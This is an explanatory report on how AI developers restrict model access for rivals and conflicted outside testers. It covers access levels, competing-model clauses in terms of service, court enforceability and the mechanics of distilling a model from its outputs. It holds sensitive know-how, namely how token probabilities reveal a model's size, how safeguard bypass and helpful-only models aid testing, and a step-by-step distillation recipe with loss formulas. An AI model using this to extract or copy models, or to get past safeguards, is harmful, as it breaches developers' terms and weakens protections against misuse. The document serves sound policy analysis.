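# Excluding competitors and conflicted researchers from access to AI models

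## Competitors, conflicted researchers and outside scrutiny

Companies that build large AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sell access to them widely, but their contracts forbid customers from using the models to build rival ones. Some developers have also cut off competing firms, restricted certain kinds of AI research on their services, or screened outside testers for conflicts of interest. They usually say they do this to prevent copying. But people who check a developer's safety claims can look much like people who would copy its product, both in their applications and in usage logs.

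Suppose a university group trains small open models (models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download) and also tests commercial models for dangerous behaviour. It asks a developer for access to find out whether a new model will help a user break into a computer network. The group would send thousands of prompts and keep the answers, which would also be decent training data for its own models. One of its students has an upcoming internship at a rival company. The group also publishes its methods, so rivals can read them. None of this is unusual, and whether the developer should agree depends a good deal on exactly what the group wants to see.

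### What each level of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defined terms for types of access that later work has adopted. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings, white-box access covers the full system, and outside-the-box access supplies contextual information about it. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) built a fuller taxonomy on these terms and concluded that deeper access makes results more reliable and leaks more likely. Applicants tend to describe the access they want in more concrete terms.

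The shallowest option is the public chat service, which is open to anyone with an account. It shows testers what ordinary users see, which is useful, but the safeguards on a released product can hide what the model can do, and usage limits can keep testers from gathering enough answers for a statistically sound result. A rival using the service learns how good the product is, which it could also learn from any customer.

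An API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives its answers, lets people query the model on a larger scale. The university group can write a script that asks a question in hundreds of variations and counts the dangerous answers. A rival can use much the same script to collect training data. Some APIs also return the probability that the model gave to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A tester can use these probabilities to estimate how often a behaviour would occur, without waiting for it to turn up in samples. Charnock and colleagues, citing work from 2024 by Nicholas Carlini and others, note that the probabilities also reveal something about the model's design. A model computes them for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Someone who collects enough sets of probabilities can work out the length of that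 list, which is a clue to the model's size.

Testing a model only through queries leaves gaps, because nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. Charnock and colleagues point out that such black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off).

Fine-tuning goes further by letting the customer supply examples on which the developer's system trains a copy of the model. A tester can use it to uncover abilities that safety training suppresses, and so get a better upper bound on what a determined user could make the model do. This test matters most when ordinary customers can also fine-tune the model. A rival that fine-tunes the model learns how easily the model adapts to new tasks and gets a specialised version without having to build one from scratch.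 Fine-tuning also creates a security risk, because a set of examples that defeats the safeguards would help anyone who obtained it.

Access to a model before its release lets testers find problems while the developer can still act on them. Testers usually have little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had about a week. For OpenAI's GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) gives two to three weeks as the longest continuous access. A competitor with early access would learn what the developer was about to release, and roughly how good it was, before the rest of the market did. Access to checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model taken during training, would also let the competitor see which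 abilities had appeared by each stage.

Developers can also give testers versions with safeguards removed, by switching off the filters or providing a "helpful-only" model that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. At least one of GPT-5's outside testers had both. When the ordinary model refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether it is capable of writing one. The helpful-only model largely resolves that uncertainty. But it is also the version a malicious tester would most want for a real attack, and a rival could collect its answers without having to filter out refusals.

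Testers and copiers overlap most in wanting a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The raw text helps testers tell a refusal or a poor performance from a real limit of ability. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), published by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports Anthropic's finding that copiers are more interested in this reasoning than in the final answers.

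Internal records are at the far end of the range of access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of what its outside assessors may receive, which ranges from source code and training data to monitoring systems and conversations with the company's researchers. Such records let an outsider check whether a developer's published results match its private ones. Without them, the outsider has to rely on the developer's word. In one evaluation, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, received only OpenAI's attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own.

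Developers began to open these records further in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised something similar, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory and one of the pilot's assessors, agreed. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* told readers not to compare the laboratory's six weeks on site with an employee's access.

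METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a rival could learn from internal records. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If that explanation is right, much of the evidence that persuaded METR would also have helped a rival.

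### Why checkers and rivals overlap

A competitor is a company that builds or sells models that rival the developer's. A conflicted researcher is one whose job, funding, shares or business plans give them a stake in the result or in a rival's success. The stake can also favour the developer, as when a tester hopes to work for the developer.

External scrutiny is testing, research or reporting by people outside the developer that could confirm or contradict its claims about a model. Much of it comes from universities and journalists, and some from third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its safety claims. A developer cannot replace it simply by publishing more because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security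 Institute, considers the science too young for an outside test to certify that a system is safe, but it values such tests as an independent check on companies' claims.

Distillation, the form of copying that developers complain about most, means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic noted in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but it objected to competitors distilling another laboratory's models without permission.

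One organisation can easily fall under several of these headings. Microsoft, which invests in OpenAI and sells models of its own, sent a red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) to test GPT-5 before release. Anthropic has held early talks about evaluation with Hugging Face, which distributes open models and trains some itself. Transluce lists training models for oversight among its research programmes. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

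Investments and job moves also connect AI companies with their outside evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes several of these connections. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman could not establish whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any say in the company. He also found that Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR, and was then credited on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI.

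Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. But people gain much of that expertise by building such models, which means working for the developer or one of its rivals. A rule that excluded everyone with a tie to either would leave few people who could do the work. Academics are further from the industry, but they publish their findings. Developers could learn from the Carlini result what to stop revealing, but anyone else could use it to learn what to look for.

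### Four means of exclusion

The first restriction every customer meets is in the contract terms, where a competing-model clause forbids using a service or its outputs to build a competing product or train a competing model. Such clauses can also affect testers. *Silent Updates* (2026) counted six of nine providers as restricting benchmarking, the systematic comparison of models. Only Cohere did so explicitly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI were counted because their competing-product language could plausibly cover benchmarking, so the figure measures legal uncertainty more than outright prohibition. That uncertainty may be enough to stop a university whose lawyers read the terms, but it will hardly deter someone who opens accounts under false names. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) adds that terms typically grow stricter over time and that some already prevent academics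 from testing models in sensitive uses such as police interviews.

Closing an account is a blunter measure, which developers base on the customer's identity or behaviour. Anthropic revoked OpenAI's API access in July 2025, and it has closed tens of thousands of accounts that it linked to distillation, some within two hours of the first attempt. Honest researchers also risk losing their accounts. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that companies enforcing their terms had also suspended accounts used for safety research, and that they did not state clearly which tests they would allow.

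A developer can also leave an account open but restrict certain kinds of work. Typically a classifier, a program that sorts requests or accounts into categories, flags the unwanted requests, and the developer refuses them or answers with an older or weaker model, known as a fallback. One of Anthropic's classifiers blocks attempts to make Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it out between particular tags. A researcher studying whether a model's reasoning is honest might well send such requests. The classifier assesses only the request, so the researcher's good reasons make no difference unless the developer has made a separate arrangement.

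Developers vet applicants for access that is not on sale. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who works on site, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Developers now also vet applicants for lower levels of access, though less strictly. In February 2026 Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters had exploited those routes most often. The university group would apply through an educational account or a security research programme.

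### Two errors and who pays for them

A developer can admit someone who copies, or it can refuse someone who checks.

Giving access to a rival that copies the model hurts the developer first, because the rival gets cheaply what the developer spent heavily to make. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic argues that the public is harmed too, because companies have released distilled models without safeguards to match their abilities, which raises the risk of biological and cyber misuse. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, though that does not make it wrong. It is a good argument for excluding a laboratory that could get close to the frontier by copying, but a much weaker one for excluding a university group with a small model.

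An honest tester can also accidentally give access to someone who wants to copy the model. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and ran up a substantial bill. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The theft would have been more serious if the key had given access to a helpful-only model.

Measures to stop people from copying AI models also burden ordinary customers. 许 reported that some had to rewrite their software to fit Anthropic's new protections. Anthropic also charges for requests that a safeguard blocks, provided that the safeguard wrongly flags fewer than one in a thousand, so legitimate users can pay for requests that were blocked by mistake.

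A developer that refuses access to an outside researcher may miss a warning about its model, and the researcher loses a project. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits government testers with findings that helped it improve its security. But most of the harm falls on the model's users, the businesses that buy it, and governments, who had no part in the decision. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deceptive behaviour, warned in May that without deeper access outsiders may soon struggle to verify any rigorous claim about whether developers can keep control of their models. Apollo has since run into this problem in its own work with OpenAI, so a developer can evidently do much of the same harm by limiting access as by refusing it. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026),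 Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed the four-month pilot and that it may now be unable to determine whether the company's models can act against users.

Developers can see lost sales in their accounts, but they can't see the flaws that an excluded tester would have found. This probably makes them more inclined to refuse evaluators access to internal records, since refusing loses them no revenue. Charnock and colleagues think this inclination is unwarranted. They rate leaks by evaluators as unlikely and expect ordinary precautions, such as temporary accounts and audit trails, to contain most of the risk. On the API, developers have a financial reason to allow access, because copiers are paying customers. Anthropic says that it gave up meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens, by turning them away. A developer that considered only its income would therefore be too lax about large-scale copying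 and too strict about access to internal records, where outsiders could learn the most.

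## What the terms of service forbid

Most developers include a competing-model clause in their terms, but the wording varies. OpenAI limits what customers may do with its models' outputs, while Anthropic limits what they may use the service for. On a literal reading, a start-up could use ChatGPT to design an office assistant that competes with OpenAI's own, as long as it didn't train a competing model, but could not use Claude to design a rival to an Anthropic product.

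### The clauses compared

Anthropic and OpenAI each have separate terms for individuals and businesses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) apply to people who use the Claude chatbot, and its commercial terms, dated June 2025, cover the API. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, had recorded no change to the commercial terms by 21 October 2026. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to individual ChatGPT users. OpenAI replaced its business agreement on 1 January 2026. The business clause below comes from the May 2025 version, but OpenAI uses the same wording in its 2026 agreement for American government buyers.

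Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek may have changed their terms since the 2025 versions shown here. The Mistral entry is based on the count in *Silent Updates*.

| Terms and version | Who agrees to them | What counts as competing | What the rule covers | Reverse engineering | Exception for research or benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, consumer (8 October 2025) | Individual users | Products or services that compete with Anthropic's, "including" training AI models | The whole service | Banned, unless the law overrides the ban | None |
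| Anthropic, commercial (17 June 2025) | API and business customers | Competing products or services, including competing AI models | The whole service | Banned, along with duplicating the service | None, but Anthropic can approve a use |
| OpenAI, consumer (1 January 2026) | Individual users | Models that compete with OpenAI | Outputs | Banned, unless the law overrides the ban | None |
| OpenAI, business (May 2025 wording) | Customers, who answer for their end users | AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Outputs | Banned, including model extraction | Only for classifiers the customer keeps private, and for OpenAI's own fine-tuning |
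| Google, Gemini API (2025) | Developers using the API | Models that compete with the Gemini API or Google AI Studio | The service | Banned, including extraction of weights | None |
| Meta, Llama 4 licence (April 2025) | Anyone who uses the weights | No ban, but the largest companies need a separate licence | Outputs may train other models, on conditions | No ban | None needed |
| xAI, consumer and enterprise (2025) | Individuals; businesses | Competing models or services; for businesses, "similar" products too | Service and outputs; for businesses, the service | Not compared | Not compared |
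| Mistral, hosted services (2026) | Customers | Competing products | Not compared | Not compared | Not compared |
| DeepSeek (January 2025) | Users of its chat service and API | No ban | Outputs may train other models | Not compared | Academic research expressly allowed |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines "compete". This omission matters more to Anthropic's customers, because Anthropic's clause covers products of every kind and the company keeps adding products. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* notes that Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare in January 2026. A firm that sold software to hospitals might have become a competitor that month.

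Anthropic's consumer terms are also ambiguous about what counts as competing. They ban developing competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". A lawyer could read this as covering the training of any model, however small, or equally as covering only models that compete. The commercial clause refers to "competing AI models", which removes most of the doubt and gives researchers a good reason to use the API.

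*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* found that Google had separate terms for the Gemini API and for its APIs in general, as well as a policy on prohibited uses of generative AI. It concluded that users would struggle to know which applied.

These clauses bind only the people who agree to them, so they don't bind someone who simply downloads a collection of Claude's answers from a public website. But Anthropic also forbids its customers from supporting anyone else's attempt to build a competing model, so the person who posted the answers may be in breach.

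The restrictions also apply to schools and teachers. Anthropic's *Terms of service* for American schools repeat the commercial clause, and OpenAI's terms for teachers include its consumer ban. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* proposes a standard "research use" addendum, modelled on academic licences for commercial software, that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

### Developers that allow distillation

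Meta's licence for Llama 2, released in July 2023, forbade anyone to use the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta kept that ban for Llama 3 and dropped it with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Developers can now train other models on Llama's outputs, but if they distribute the result they must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Meta kept a restriction aimed at its biggest rivals. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse.

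DeepSeek is more permissive. It released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence with almost no conditions, and its terms of use explicitly allow customers to use outputs from its hosted service for distillation.

Some companies that forbid distillation of their hosted models allow it for models whose weights they publish. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which places no limits on outputs, and Mistral has used the same licence for many of its models. Google's 2024 terms for Gemma, its family of open models, allowed distillation but treated the new model as a derivative of Gemma, so Gemma's use restrictions also applied to it. But when xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, it barred people from using the outputs to train other general-purpose models.

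A research group that only needs a strong model to generate training data can therefore often avoid the problem by choosing a different model, but a group studying Claude or GPT in particular can't.

### Publishing a benchmark

API customers may generally publish benchmarks, because neither Anthropic's commercial clause nor OpenAI's business agreement forbids it. The customer owns the outputs. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) and its terms for schools also class prompts and outputs as the customer's own confidential information, so the duty of confidentiality doesn't stop the customer from publishing them.

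It is less clear what happens when the benchmark also guides work on a competing model. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access in 2025, after OpenAI had, among other things, compared Claude with its own models. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* quotes a WIRED report in which Anthropic's spokesman said that OpenAI would still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluation, as was standard across the industry. His statement is useful evidence of how Anthropic interprets its clause, but an exception written into the clause would be more useful to a university's lawyers.

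Researchers take a bigger risk if they run a benchmark through a consumer account. Anthropic bars automated access without an API key, and OpenAI bars individual users from extracting outputs automatically, so a script that sends thousands of questions through either company's chat website breaks that company's terms. Anthropic's consumer terms also prohibit conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms", and a bad benchmark result could harm its reputation. Anthropic may not have written that term with critics in mind, but anyone reviewing the suspension of a tester's account should ask whether the company relied on it.

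Database companies once banned customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published a comparison of database systems in which Oracle's performed badly. Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, reportedly tried to have DeWitt fired. Oracle then added the ban to its licence, and other vendors copied it. People in the industry still call such terms "DeWitt clauses". They made it hard for buyers to compare products using anything but the vendors' own figures.

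These restrictions have met some resistance. In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which sold the McAfee antivirus software, from using a licence term that barred customers from publishing reviews without the company's consent. In 2021 Databricks, a data company, replaced its own DeWitt clause with a term that says any rival that benchmarks Databricks must let Databricks benchmark it in return. An AI developer worried about one-sided comparisons could adopt a similar term without restricting universities.

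### Training on outputs

OpenAI lets business customers train a small safety classifier on its outputs if they keep the classifier to themselves. The exception in OpenAI's business agreement covers models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data" that the customer doesn't distribute or sell. An earlier version of the agreement, the *Business Terms*, also contained this exception. But academics usually release their classifiers so that others can check the results, and a group that does so loses the exception. It then has to argue that its classifier doesn't compete with OpenAI, which offers its own moderation tool, so it is unclear whether the agreement allows released classifiers.

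Anthropic allows some classifiers too, though its guidance is hard to follow. Its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lets customers train models that don't compete with Anthropic's, such as tools that sort content or detect anomalies. A safety classifier fits that description well. But the page begins with a general ban on training models without written permission, and it also forbids "using Outputs as training targets for models". A researcher would be doing that if they asked Claude to label ten thousand messages as safe or unsafe and trained a classifier to predict the labels. The sensible reading is that the permission for non-competing tools takes precedence, but a cautious group would ask Anthropic to confirm this in writing.

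The help page isn't part of the contract either. Anthropic's 2024 commercial terms limited the agreement to the terms themselves and the documents they incorporated, which included the usage policy but not the help page. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, the current usage policy bars customers from training competing models on outputs without Anthropic's authorisation.

Both companies forbid customers from training an open-weight general-purpose chatbot on their outputs. It is less clear whether they forbid training a small research model that nobody would pay to use. OpenAI's clause applies only if the model competes with OpenAI, and a researcher could reasonably argue that a model far weaker than GPT does not. That argument is weaker against Anthropic, because its help page lists general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation as prohibited regardless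 of size.

In March 2023, Stanford researchers released Alpaca, which they made by training LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Generating the examples cost less than $500, and the training cost less than $100. Alpaca behaved surprisingly like OpenAI's model on simple instructions. Stanford limited it to non-commercial research because Meta's licence for LLaMA required that, OpenAI's terms forbade using outputs to develop competing models, and the researchers considered the safety measures inadequate for general use. They took down the public demonstration within days.

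OpenAI's terms of 14 March 2023, the day after Alpaca's release, barred the use of outputs "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" (OpenAI, 2023). Its current terms contain much the same clause. Stanford still built Alpaca and published the training data, but the clause helped to keep businesses from using either. To avoid the clause, Databricks had more than 5,000 of its employees write about 15,000 instructions and answers by hand. The company used them to train Dolly 2.0, which it released for commercial use in April 2023.

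### Reproducing a flaw and probing the internals

Suppose that the university group finds that one model gives dangerous answers to requests written as poems, and wants to test another developer's model for the same flaw. Sending ordinary poems to the second model wouldn't break the competing-model clause, but it may break a different rule, because reproducing the flaw means getting a poem past the safeguards. OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar ban. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* found that all five providers it compared had terms against platform abuse, which often covered breaking through guardrails, and concluded that the terms would prohibit red-teaming despite its importance. A researcher can freely reproduce a flaw that shows up in normal use, such as flattering users or inventing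 legal cases, but should get permission before reproducing one that requires a jailbreak.

The group might instead want to train a small open model to have the same flaw, to study the cause. The terms don't affect this if the group writes its own training examples. If it uses the flawed model's outputs, permission again depends on whether the new model competes. A deliberately defective model seems unlikely to compete, but Anthropic's help page still lists outputs as forbidden training targets.

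OpenAI clearly bars customers from probing a model's internals through the API, because its definition of reverse engineering includes "model extraction or stealing attacks" and any attempt to discover the model's underlying components. Google also forbids extracting weights. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services" without defining either term, though a court would probably apply the clause to a researcher who worked out part of the model's weights. None of these terms stops a tester from using token probabilities to measure behaviour, but a tester who uses those probabilities to infer how the developer built the model risks breaching them.

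In 2024, Carlini and his colleagues estimated the internal dimension of an OpenAI model, and they told the affected companies before publishing. OpenAI confirmed the estimate and asked them not to print it, and they agreed. Security researchers generally have to work this way when the terms of service ban the test.

The ban on reverse engineering may also be weaker in Europe. OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's consumer terms make an exception where the law doesn't allow such a ban. The EU's directive on computer programs gives a lawful user the right to observe, study and test how a program works while using it, and voids contract terms that remove this right. It is unclear whether a court would treat a model's weights as a computer program.

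### Writing training code

Many researchers now use AI models to write the software that trains other models. OpenAI's clause covers this software because code is a form of output, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) refer to the "output" of its code-generation features, including the coding tool Codex. A customer who asks Codex to write the training program for a competing chatbot is using output to develop a competing model, even if none of the training data comes from OpenAI. The customer could still use Codex to write the training program for a weather model.

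Anthropic's clause has the same effect more directly, because it covers any use of the service to build a competing product. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI, it complained that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also built limits on some AI development work into the service itself.

In June 2026 critics complained that Anthropic's terms stop outsiders from using its models to build open models. They were right about general-purpose chatbots, which are what most people mean by open models. A group that used Claude to write the training code, generate the data or plan the experiments for one would be using the service "to build a competing product or service" and would need Anthropic's express approval. But the terms apply equally to closed chatbots, and they let a group use Claude to build an open weather model or, if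 Anthropic follows its own help page, an open tool for detecting anomalies. Much of the complaint also applies to OpenAI, whose customers can't use generated code or data for a competing open model either.

The rule is still harder on people who build open models. A closed company can pay its own staff or use its own models to do the work. A university group that releases small chatbots has fewer alternatives, and its models may count as competing even though it earns nothing from them.

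### Whether a court would enforce the clause

The most thorough sceptics are Peter Henderson, a computer scientist and lawyer at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), they point out that people routinely break such terms. When they wrote, developers had suspended accounts, but none had gone to court for damages or an injunction. They think developers had good reason not to sue, because a licence normally permits someone to use something the law protects, and they argue that copyright protects neither a model's weights nor most of its outputs.

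Under OpenAI's terms, the customer owns the model's outputs, and OpenAI assigns to the customer whatever rights it has in them, "if any". Anthropic makes a similar assignment, but only to customers who comply with its terms. In theory, then, a customer who trained a rival model on Claude's answers would never have received Anthropic's rights in them, though Anthropic may have no rights to withhold. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington held that American copyright requires a human author. A customer who writes much of a text and has the model edit it may own a copyright in the result, but this gives the developer no rights.

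A company that used copyrighted text to train a rival product could be in much more legal trouble. Ross Intelligence trained a legal search tool on Thomson Reuters editors' summaries of court decisions, and in 2025 a federal judge in Delaware found that this infringed copyright and was not fair use. Ross appealed. OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable claim to their models' answers, because no person wrote them.

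AI companies' business customers have clicked to accept a contract, and a contract can forbid things that copyright allows. A defendant sued for breach would reply that federal copyright law displaces the claim. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract claims arise under state law. Courts generally ask whether the material is of a kind that copyright law deals with, such as text, even if the particular text has no protection. They also ask whether the claim seeks to control the same acts as copyright does, such as copying, or depends on something more.

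Courts disagree about whether a contractual promise is enough to make a claim different from a copyright claim. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a software licence over a database of telephone listings that copyright didn't protect. It reasoned that a contract binds only those who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Genius, a website that publishes song lyrics, later accused Google of breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. In 2022 the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law displaced that claim.

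In 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco rejected X's attempt to use its terms against Bright Data, which had copied public posts from the site. X didn't own the posts, and the judge thought it was trying to set up a private copyright system. That decision is the most awkward for AI developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic both chose California law for most customers, and their models' outputs, like X's posts, mostly belong to someone else. A developer could argue that the case is different because Bright Data copied pages anyone could see, while a distiller pays for answers that would not otherwise exist and promises in return not to use them to compete.

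Scholars have mostly sided with the defendants. *Contractual Override* (2025) points out that Congress made a copyright owner's exclusive rights subject to limits in the same statute, including fair use. On that view, a company that removes those limits by contract gives itself broader rights than Congress gave authors. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that AI's lasting commercial value lies more in the learning that accumulates through training and feedback than in any single output, which explains why developers care so much about answers they don't own. McCabe also studies how companies use contracts to decide who gets that value.

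The developers' own conduct may also count against them. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's “The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use”* (2025) highlights the two scholars' charge that AI companies are hypocritical to defend their training on public data as fair use and then try to stop others from training on the companies' own data. Reddit's 2025 lawsuit accuses Anthropic itself of breaching Reddit's terms by training on users' posts. Competition law may also limit the clauses.

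Even a developer that won on all these points might recover little. It would have to show what it lost, and the copier has already paid for the answers. The main loss is the business that goes to the rival model. That is hard to measure, and Anthropic may have agreed not to claim it. Its 2024 commercial terms, like its current terms for schools, bar both sides from claiming lost profits and cap most damages at roughly what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. If the current commercial terms do the same, a company that spent $50,000 on copying Claude would owe Anthropic at most about $50,000 for breach of contract.

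OpenAI's May 2025 agreement protects it better. It lets OpenAI claim lost profits from a customer who breaks the restrictions, and the twelve-month cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which would presumably include large-scale copying through false accounts. Anthropic might get round its own cap by suing for fraud. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's supreme court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, though it can limit them for a simple breach of contract.

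A developer could instead ask a court to order a rival to stop copying, and both companies exempt such requests from their arbitration clauses. But the developer would have to identify the rival and bring it before the court, which is difficult if the rival used false names or is abroad. By then, the rival may have finished training.

Closing a customer's account is faster than suing and doesn't require a court. Anthropic's terms for schools, like its 2024 commercial terms, let it suspend a customer whom it "reasonably believes" to be in breach, without liability for the customer's losses. They also let it end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, so it doesn't need to prove that the customer competed with it. OpenAI's business agreement protects customers somewhat more. It lets OpenAI suspend a customer who violates it, but OpenAI must give the customer 30 days to fix a breach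 before terminating the agreement for that breach.

The clause's weakness in court therefore does little to protect researchers. Someone who loses access by mistake can appeal to the company, but a claim for damages would normally go to arbitration, and an individual user could recover at most $100 or the fees paid over a recent period, whichever is greater, from either company. Henderson and Lemley argue that courts should not enforce such terms, partly because they deter good-faith research, and would prefer legislators to decide which uses of AI to forbid. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, expect little from better consent procedures. They discuss voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that keep using terms no court would enforce. Until legislators adopt such measures, a university group whose work might count as competing is safest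 getting the developer's written approval, which the developer is free to refuse.

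## How distillation works and how much it gives a rival

RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* distinguishes two meanings of "distillation". In the technical sense, which goes back to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, a small model learns to match all the probabilities that a larger model gives to possible next words. In the everyday sense, a model is trained on text that a stronger model wrote. Developers who accuse rivals of distillation nearly always mean the everyday sense. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student.

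### From prompts to a trained student

The copier starts by choosing prompts that cover the skill it wants. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has worked on the open Olmo models, thinks this is often the hardest part. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (Lambert, 2026), he says a dataset usually has around a million prompts. Companies with customers already have a supply of prompts. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the phone maker Xiaomi replayed its own users' coding sessions through Claude.

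The copier then sends the prompts to the teacher, saves the answers and filters them. It can check maths answers against known solutions and run code to see whether it works, and it will usually discard refusals. Good filtering can replace a lot of data. In a 2025 experiment called s1, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere collected 59,000 questions with worked solutions and picked out 1,000 for difficulty, variety and quality. A student trained on those 1,000 solved 50% of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, the AIME. Training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 36.7%, and training on all 59,000 gave only 53.3%.

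A copier can also keep all the answers and give the useful ones more weight. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, estimated how much a training step on each answer would improve the student's results on a separate set of problems, and weighted the answers accordingly. They tried this on outputs altered by a defence to make them poor training material. Their student scored roughly 50% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with equal weight on every answer.

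Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. If the copier has all the teacher's probabilities, it can use the full-probability loss:

$$L_{\text{full}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid c_t)\,\log q(v \mid c_t)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer and *t* is a position in it. The context *c*ₜ is the prompt and the part of the answer before that position. *V* is the vocabulary, the list of all tokens the models can write, and *v* is one token in it. The teacher gives *v* probability *p*, and the student gives it probability *q*. The logarithm is natural. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's at every position.

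If the copier has only the text, it uses the text-only loss:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q(y_t \mid c_t)$$

The new symbol, *y*ₜ, is the token that the teacher wrote at position *t*. Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the teacher gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.08. The full-probability loss trains the student towards both numbers. If the teacher wrote "Canberra", the text-only loss rewards the student only for predicting "Canberra". But over many answers to the same question, the teacher would write "Sydney" about one time in twelve, so the text-only loss would on average pull the student in the same direction as the full-probability loss. So a copier can, in principle, make up for not having the probabilities by buying more text.

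The full-probability loss requires a probability for every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, at every position. Most APIs return only text, and those that also return probabilities usually do so for only a few of the most likely tokens. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens, which models from different companies rarely do. Lambert concluded in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in the technical sense is impossible through commercial APIs.

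### Why written reasoning is worth more than answers

The answer to a maths problem may be a single number, while the reasoning behind it can run to thousands of tokens. The student is trained to predict each of those tokens, and can learn a method from them that applies to other problems.

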